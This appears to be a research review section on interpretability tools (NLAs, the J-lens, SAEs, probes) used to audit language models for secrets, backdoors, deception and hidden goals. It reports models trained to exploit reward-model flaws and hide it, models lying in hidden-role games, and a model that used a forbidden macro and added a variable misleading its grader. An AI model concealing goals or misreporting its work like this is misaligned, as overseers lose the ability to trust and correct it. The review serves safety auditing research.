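NLAs start from summaries of text, so their descriptions might contain little else, and reconstruction does not require much more. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that read activations at those 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions copied 11 tokens in a row from the text on average, compared with about 3 for the standard design.

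But the secret-word experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* showed that NLA descriptions do depend on the activation. On identical text, descriptions named a fine-tuned copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe vectors that no text had produced, made by combining activations for three words of an analogy, as in king − man + woman. At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

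The same method can describe the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. It recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, even from tokens before the user's message. Auditors often have both versions of a model, and subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes much of what the text alone contributes. But a secret word is a single concept that fine-tuning has made prominent. When fine-tuning had made models broadly misaligned, NLAs did worse than the best methods for comparing models, though better than a method without access to the activations.

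### More layers, more positions and longer training

An NLA misses some things because it reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA for Qwen3-8B did better on six secret words when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer than when they gave it one from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They therefore built a verbalizer that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 and a weighted combination of activations from earlier positions. The reconstructor still has to rebuild only layer 24. For the last 50 training steps, a language model also rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones.

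The combined changes improved most of their scores, and the final stage made claims considerably more accurate. That stage had to be short because penalizing false claims throughout training mainly made the text vague. For example, one document described an event with gift cards from Cornell University. The ordinary NLA wrote about Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the version penalized throughout training mentioned a "likely university setting".

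Longer training did not always help. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might have used on a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace such information with something more useful for rebuilding layer 24. Adding layers to the input does not stop training from favouring information that helps reconstruction. Scores on whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer stayed flat after the first 100 steps. The activations may contain little of that information, although Denamganaï's probe did find it in two other models. The NLAs kept getting better at recovering secret words for most of the training, so they may just need longer training to report some kinds of information.

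Describing every token of a long transcript is expensive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over a window reduces the number of descriptions, but it dilutes a signal that is present at only one token. Bazzani and Mossing found that wider windows made secret words harder to recover but made it easier to notice that the model had invented a result, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage.

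Auditors can instead choose which tokens to read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* compared ways of choosing them, using 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts containing attacks, lies or secrets. On three of four datasets, reading only the 5% of positions selected by a simple program achieved about 96% of the success rate of reading them all. The program used only the chat's structure, but it had learned from labelled examples in which each kind of threat appeared in a predictable part of the conversation. An auditor who does not know what to look for has no such examples, and a program trained on familiar threats could skip the positions where an unfamiliar one is visible.

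## How much of its own processing can a model put into words?

All the explainers so far read a model's activations from outside. An auditor can also ask the model what it is doing, but even an honest answer would omit any information that the model uses but cannot put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for finding the part of an activation that a model can put into words, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

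### The Jacobian lens and J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to say each token, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the method computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where h_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. Each token also gets a direction in activation space, its J-lens vector.

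Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to say a word from its use in one context. Suppose strengthening approval by 1 raises the score for "approved" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts, an average of 0.6. Strengthening dishonesty raises the score for "dishonest" by 0.3 where the model is accusing someone, lowers it by 0.3 where the model is covering something up, and leaves it unchanged in the third text. The average is zero, so the lens does not connect dishonesty with that word, even though strengthening dishonesty changed the word's score in two of the three texts.

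A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. J-space is the set of activations that such combinations can produce. The J-space part of an activation is the closest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two. This is a sparse decomposition like an SAE's, but both the directions and their labels come from the model's own tokens.

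In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens produced mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, it listed concepts that were often in neither the input nor the output. About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than random directions did. The number of separate ideas active at once is probably smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared among the top 25 tokens at any point, even when all these layers were pooled, and one or two appeared at a single layer.

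### Exchanging one concept for another

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This result follows partly from the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that make a model say a word. The team therefore repeated the test with concept vectors found without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

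A further test used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing the unstated "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The team found vectors for the middle steps by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same concept. The J-space part of these vectors typically accounted for 10–15% of their variance.

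| What the researchers exchanged | Naming task: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Single J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens readings for the concept held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the team scaled every change to the same size, which gives the J-space part more weight than it normally has. That part has 6.5% of a vector's squared length, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is nearly four times as long as that part. But size does not seem to explain the gap. When the team added each part to the activations in a related experiment, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength.

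The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In the final layers, J-lens vectors nearly coincide with the directions that produce output tokens, so holding their readings fixed would stop the model from naming the concept by almost any route. The 6% for two-step questions is more informative because the team fixed only the readings for the middle step and left the answer free to change. Most of the remainder's influence on these answers seems to pass through J-space.

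### What the model can do without J-space

Some processing uses information without drawing on the form the model can put into words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space while it read the question. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

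In other cases, the information appears in the J-lens only when someone asks for it. To continue a text with fixed line widths, the model has to track how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of one passage, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

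The team also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except directions for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, judged grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted phrases from passages about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with the strongest version of the removal. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it then had less to hold in its activations.

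The boundary between the two groups of tasks is not entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve J-space, yet scores on trivia questions also fell below Haiku's. The tasks the model could still do well mostly require choosing a label or copying a phrase, while those it did worse on mostly require producing new words. Removing J-space may therefore impair the model's ability to produce words as well as its reasoning.

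SAE latents give another estimate of how much lies outside J-space. For each latent, Gurnee and colleagues measured whether its direction scored highly on a few tokens or weakly on many. They excluded latents that simply promote the next word. The share that pointed clearly along J-space peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. Typical latents outside J-space responded to the first digit of a page range in a citation, or to the variable in a loop that counts down. An auditor would rarely need the model to report these. The 15% figure depends on the dictionary, because one latent may mix verbalizable and unverbalizable information.

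### Why a self-report can be incomplete or misleading

The line-width experiment shows that an auditor's question can bring information into J-space. This makes more of the model's processing reportable. But a correct answer of "46" does not show that the number was in a reportable form while the model was choosing line breaks, because the model may have converted it only in response to the question.

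An instruction can also change J-space without changing the model's other representations. In one test, researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed near its usual reading, though it rose strongly on real Python code. J-space can also omit something the model represents about the text. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly, but "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

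A model may also leave out information it could put into words. The researchers asked the model to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started the model's reply with the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. An auditor who read only the reply would find no sign of the conflict. NLAs described similarly unspoken suspicions of being tested, but the evidence here comes from a method that does not generate text.

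The J-lens can miss verbalizable information too. It rests on a linear approximation averaged over many texts, and some of its lists were impossible to interpret. It is unclear whether early layers look noisy because they contain nothing verbalizable or because the approximation fails there. When the researchers swapped one concept for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of 48 on number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number words.

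A vocabulary of single tokens again limits what the lens can name. On a question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest it could get was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from texts in which each word was about to appear. The extended version handled long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes listed the final answer instead of the steps leading to it. Someone also still has to choose the words beforehand.

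Like the logit lens, the J-lens cannot express relations such as who approved what, even with a longer word list. The 6–7% figure therefore measures how much of certain vectors a limited set of words can reconstruct, not the share of its thoughts that a model can report. Variance is a poor guide to importance here too.

### Outside commentary and tests on open models

Anthropic invited responses from researchers in several fields and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory of information sharing in the brain that inspired the work. They point out that experiments on people also use verbal report to decide which information is accessible. They find it striking that representations chosen only because the model could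 report them turned out to serve its reasoning as well. They suspect that 25 active tokens overstates the number of separate contents, since several tokens can describe one object or scene.

One experiment tested whether J-space helps a model avoid a word. Researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked Sonnet 4.5 either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but across 63 such items it made the model about five times as likely to give the implied answer when it was supposed to avoid it. A concept in J-space can therefore help keep a word out of the output, which is another reason not to treat a model's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

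In a separate response, Butlin and colleagues argue that tokens are a poor match for concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" are different tokens with much the same meaning. A model may also have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, though neither has its own token. They accept that some representations are unusually accessible but are not convinced that these form a single system. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it could group representations that have little else in common.

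Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments on multilingual text and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related in the model's output space. The original study has some evidence against this explanation for its own results, because swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

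Qwen's vocabulary also shows how the choice of tokens limits a lens. It has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and these appeared in the J-lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Weakening them in the activations made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The finding is preliminary, because removing them entirely had little effect and the team chose the prompts by hand. Still, a model without such tokens might represent the same thing, and its J-lens could not show it as a single token.

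*J-Space* (2026) ran a smaller test of the lens on Google's Gemma-3-4b, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens did not list "spider" until after layer 26. The test used one prompt and changed no activations, so it reproduces only the lens's readings. Neither of these tests split activations into the J-space part and the remainder, so the evidence for the 59% and 5% figures comes only from Anthropic's own models.

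### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

According to the privileged access hypothesis, a model can report things about its own states that an equally capable outsider could not infer from the same text. An accurate self-report is not enough to support this hypothesis, because the model may have inferred the answer from the text, as an outsider could.

Injected concepts provide a stricter test because nothing in the text reveals them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told models that a thought might have been inserted into their activations, added a concept vector in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, so a tendency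 to say the word was not enough.

Gurnee and colleagues used a less demanding variant. They added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question, wrote the start of its answer for it, claiming to have detected a thought, and checked which word it would say next. The model named the injected concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" earlier in the answer, so the vector did not make it say the word at every opportunity. But almost any noun would fit at that point in the answer, so a vector that makes "lightning" more likely could produce the correct word without the model monitoring its own state.

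The team also tested how the injected concept reaches the answer. They disabled the 1% of attention heads in these layers that were best at copying J-space content from one token to another, which reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend on information passing from the activations on the question to those on the answer. People disagree about whether this causal connection is enough to count as introspection.

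Trained self-explainers provide further evidence for privileged access, since Llama described its own activations better than Qwen described them. But Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found evidence against it. They asked 21 open models questions such as whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, although privileged access should have given it an advantage. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. They note that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour.

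These results may be compatible. An injected concept is a single prominent idea, often with a one-word name, and the experiment places it where the model can report it. Judging how probable a sentence is, or adding two small numbers, may work more like tracking a line's width, with steps that never enter J-space. A model could then have privileged access to some of its states and have to guess about others. Researchers could test this by repeating Song and colleagues' comparison on information already shown to be in J-space and on similar information outside it. If the hypothesis is right, self-reports should have an advantage only in the first case.

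### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could sometimes report whether they had a backdoor, but by default could not state the trigger. The trigger looks like information that a model holds but cannot put into words, although there are at least two ways this could happen.

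Suppose a model approves any bridge without checking when the request contains the phrase "under schedule nine". Its weights contain a rule linking the phrase to approval. If an auditor asks about triggers without using the phrase, the rule may stay inactive, so the activations might not represent the phrase at all. In that case, the J-lens, an SAE and an activation oracle would all fail to find it. Language models often learn associations in only one direction, so a model that has learned to respond to the trigger may be unable to recall the trigger when asked about the behaviour.

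When the phrase is present, the activations must carry some sign of it, because the model responds to it. But the model might handle it as automatically as it handles line widths. An auditor who already knew the trigger could test this by including it in the input and asking the model what had changed its answer. If the model named the phrase, it had probably failed earlier because it could not retrieve it. If the model could not name the phrase, and removing the J-space part of the activations left the backdoor working, the model would be acting on information in a form it could not report. The phrase's absence from the J-lens would not be enough to show this, because no single token stands for "under schedule nine".

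## Could safety-relevant computation systematically escape the explainer's vocabulary?

A rule that links "under schedule nine" to approval would be rare in ordinary text, and the model might have learned it only in the last stage of training. By the frequency rule, a general dictionary would probably have no latent for it. If much of what auditors look for is like this, dictionaries will miss dangerous concepts more often than harmless ones, and their average scores won't show this difference.

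### The argument

The argument for systematic omission has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some concepts that matter for safety are rare in text, abstract, or newly formed in training.
2. Decompositions favour concepts that are frequent, concrete and easy to write as a few directions.
3. Explainers inherit the preferences of the decomposition or training data behind them.
4. Explanations therefore omit safety-relevant concepts more often than others.

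Suppose a model represents 1,000 concepts, 20 of which matter for safety, and a dictionary covers 600 of the 1,000. If the omissions are random, it covers about 12 of the 20 safety-relevant concepts. If they are systematic, it might cover only one, even though its overall coverage is still 60%. A second dictionary would fill most of the random gaps, but it could miss the same 19 concepts if the gaps have a common cause.

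The difference also affects how much an auditor can conclude from a report that mentions no hidden aim. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim and the explainer never reports one falsely. If the explainer detects 60% of hidden aims, such a report lowers the probability of one from 10% to about 4%. If it detects only 5%, the probability falls only to 9.5%. An auditor who knows only the explainer's average coverage would assume 4% even when 9.5% is correct.

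### Latents about lying, and models that lie

Many safety-relevant concepts are common in text, because people write a great deal about lies, crime and violence. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code and the making of bioweapons. They warn against reading too much into this finding, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

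A large dictionary will also contain something that seems to fit almost any concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to human annotations of photographs. An untrained SAE's scores rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096. A latent that matches "deception" is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it on a model that is deceiving.

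DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, ran such a test with a game of hidden roles. The model secretly leads one team, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and lying is its best way to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then looked up latents with relevant automatic labels in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active, and it may have responded to the hidden roles rather than the lie.

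Turning deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B to their lowest or highest setting did not stop the model from lying about its role either, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. These results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model.

Features labelled as deception may miss a lie in a game because labelling models write the labels from texts that mention betrayal or misinformation, while a player who lies about its team just names the wrong team. The model may also represent the lie as a move in a game. In either case, the dictionary has a label for deception but fails to report an act of deception, and counting safety-related labels would not reveal this gap.

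The activations may still distinguish lies from honest answers. *Rift* (2026) had two models invent their own lies and compared an internal measure called residual rank between those lies and truthful answers to the same questions. Residual rank was higher for every lie. It rose further when the prompt told the model to hide the lie, but that prompt was also longer, which can raise residual rank by itself. The comparison didn't need a labelled latent, so information that a "deception" label misses may be available in another form.

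DeLeeuw's team found something similar with 149 prompts about insider trading. The latents' activation strengths, without their labels, formed separate clusters for responses that carried out a trade and responses that refused. But the latents that differed most between the two groups concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. These latents may have separated trading from refusing without indicating much about whether the model was honest.

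### What dictionary training favours

In the study of concept annotations, purple underparts are an example of a rare concept without a latent. Very few of the birds in the photographs have them. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed it, which the researchers attribute to too few training examples.

Co-occurrence can also keep a feature out of the vocabulary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The sparsity penalty even favours a single latent for both, as with the blue squares. This could obscure a model's motives. If a model does something odd for a hidden reason, the behaviour and the reason may nearly always appear together, and a labelling model that sees only text would name the behaviour.

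Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe-SAIL* that the choice of L0 can also work against safety concepts. They trained dictionaries of 20,480 latents on the MLP outputs at one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find the safety latents, they paired each text with a rewrite that left out the sensitive concept and looked for latents active on the original but not the rewrite.

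| L0 | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would have picked the one with no safety latents. Weng and colleagues explain that safety concepts occupy small regions of activation space. As L0 rises, the latents cover common concepts more evenly, leaving fewer for those regions.

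But the table does not show that safety concepts are affected more than others. At an L0 of 2,000, each latent is active on about 10% of tokens on average, so few latents of any kind would distinguish a text from a close rewrite. Counting latents for cookery or football at each L0 would show whether safety is a special case.

*Safe-SAIL* also provides good evidence against systematic escape. With a suitable L0 and training text, the team built a public collection of 1,758 labelled safety latents from several layers, covering subjects as specific as human trafficking. The model refused an English request about selling a child but gave a harmful answer to the same request in Hindi, where several latents for exploitation activated much more weakly. The weak activations probably reflected the model's actual failure to recognise what the request was about.

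However, all four domains are topics that a text can be about. The paper lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, among the areas the collection does not yet cover. Searching by topic would not be enough to gather training text for deceptive alignment.

### Harmful intent

A user's intent to cause harm is more abstract than the topic of a text. A request to count the words in a bomb recipe mentions bombs but is harmless, while a jailbreak can hide a harmful request inside a role-play. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs capture harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including types of jailbreak absent from the training data.

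Each classifier's score is how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary probe on the whole activation scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

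The probe transferred better to new jailbreaks than the SAE latents did. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to do better, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

A further test showed that some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstructions. The researchers trained one probe on the real activations and another on the reconstructions. The second probe scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, a gap about 27 times as large. The reconstructions therefore lacked information about intent that hardly mattered until the prompts changed, and an auditor who checked the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have found almost nothing wrong.

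Harmful intent is probably not rare in chats, so a shortage of examples is an incomplete explanation. Smith and colleagues consider several others and suspect a mixture. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many weak clues and the SAE may be working as designed. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns as well as the real ones, with nothing to make a classifier favor the real ones.

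Whatever the cause, the dictionary did not give an explainer a usable name for harmful intent, while a simple probe trained on examples detected it. The team also cites work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAEs did. These results weaken the case that safety-relevant information is out of reach, but probes help only with properties that researchers already suspect.

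SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the dataset that nobody had suspected. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because all the questions in an early version of the dataset were harmless. The team removed this and other accidental clues before training the final classifiers, so the probe's score also depends partly on the SAE.

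### A model that exploits its graders

The most direct test of the argument uses a model that researchers misaligned on purpose. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human rater. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Researchers at Anthropic taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about such mistakes by training it on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Others are dangerous, such as scoring responses lower when they tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

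An auditor who asks for enough recipes will notice the chocolate, but will find it harder to discover what connects it with the medical advice, which is that the model has learned about these flaws in reward models and exploits them. This concept has all the properties in the argument. It is rare in general text because the paper is fictitious, it is abstract enough to cover both recipes and medicine, and the model learned it late in training.

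In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the case to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When an outer process ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

The dictionary's training text made a large difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model, but failed with one trained on text that did not include the synthetic documents. Both dictionaries were applied to the same model, so the gap came from the dictionary.

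The better data may have helped by giving the concept its own latent. Alternatively, the SAE may have worked as an elaborate search engine, with latents that led the agents to incriminating documents in the training data. In that case, the SAE would be much less useful to an auditor without access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on general text alone, at the same layer just before the middle of the model, and gave them to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent won if its report established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. With the SAE, agents found latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept that unites them. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate in any condition.

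Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found activation descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". In a separate check, the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

The NLA's training text did not contain the documents, but its two halves began as copies of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them. Both halves already had the concept in their weights, and training apparently taught the verbalizer to express it. An explainer that starts as a copy of the model under study can thus describe concepts missing from its own training text.

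Training on the model under study had the opposite effect on Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, perhaps because their training objective, unlike an NLA's, did not reward naming the secret.

The success also depended on the layer. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Earlier work had also found no latents for reward-model bias in later layers, so by that point the model may have turned the general idea into specific plans, such as adding chocolate. The researchers chose an earlier layer because that work had located the concept there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have this information. The team's standard NLAs also read activations from about two-thirds of the way through, so an audit with only one of those would probably have missed the root cause.

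Other details limit how far the result extends. The team changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules gave it too little. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, they found the documents almost immediately with a query such as "reward model", and the NLA did not help.

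The case is also somewhat artificial because the documents name the hidden concept in plain English. A model that discovered the same flaws by trial and error might never have read a description of what it was doing. Anthropic has made a version of the misaligned model from Llama 3.3 70B, so other groups can repeat the comparison with different explainers. This version withstands attempts to expose it through conversation alone.

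NLAs have also found an unstated motive that nobody had planted. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it had not. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

Auditors can also miss dangerous behaviour for reasons unrelated to any decomposition. One of Bricken's agents, which tests models only by talking to them, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A reader of the report pointed out that the ones it missed included two of the more dangerous, deliberate underperformance in research and hard-coded answers to tests. Ten behaviours are too few to establish a pattern, but an agent that uses no dictionary could also miss more dangerous behaviours more often than less dangerous ones.

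### When there may be nothing to name

The experiments on reward-model bias could show a gap in the dictionary because the researchers knew what the model had learned. Researchers usually don't know this, so a missing latent may instead mean that the model lacks the concept. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, faced this problem when studying confabulation, in which a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it cannot answer. Of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147.

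Kazei searched a public dictionary of 32,768 latents for any that distinguished refusals from wrong answers just before the model began its reply. Several were associated with refusing. The clearest was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Adding its direction to the activation made the model start with typical refusal words, such as "As of", on all 30 questions tested, none of which it had originally refused. Kazei found no comparable latent for wrong answers. The best candidates represented topics, phrasing and answer format.

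A supporter of the systematic argument could cite this as a missing warning sign, but Kazei limits the claim to this one dictionary and notes that a signal could exist without a latent for it. The dictionary left half of the variance unexplained and came from an earlier version of the model, before instruction tuning.

But the model may not represent that it is confabulating. Kazei suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt in which the fact is missing. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not track that. Probe results support this reading. On the same questions, probes predicted whether Qwen's answers would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better than classifiers that used only features of the question, a difference within the noise.

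Llama 3.2 3B would be a better model to test. On two other sets of questions, probes on its activations beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points, so it apparently represents something about whether its answer will be correct. If a good dictionary for Llama also had no latent for this, the omission would be much harder to explain away.

Unspoken awareness of being tested raises the same difficulty. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning, while still writing § in its answers as a visible sign of that awareness.

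How often the symbol appears depends on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation, and in none when the model was told that it was not. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it appeared almost every time by default.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what § means. The table shows the best version of each tool, scored the same way as the classifiers for harmful intent.

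| Tool | Versions compared | Best median score on four sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.66 |
| J-lens | 22 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.63 |

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. On one of the four sets, none of the best versions clearly beat guessing. The study did not test SAEs, so it provides no direct evidence about dictionaries. It shows that a concept can be hard to detect with three tools that work in quite different ways, even though the cues that revealed the test were often conspicuous.

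The § sign is an imperfect marker of the model's awareness that it is being evaluated, which would make any tool look worse. On one set of prompts, the model wrote § only 71% of the time even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, so a missing § does not prove that the model was unaware. The sign also tends to appear where the original model would have remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where it would have remarked that someone seemed to be testing its intentions, and this second kind of awareness matters more for safety tests.

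### Eliciting latent knowledge

A complete dictionary would not remove every systematic gap, because an explainer also has to learn what its words refer to. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show after any action. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may represent the theft, since predicting the video correctly depends on information about the picture, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong.

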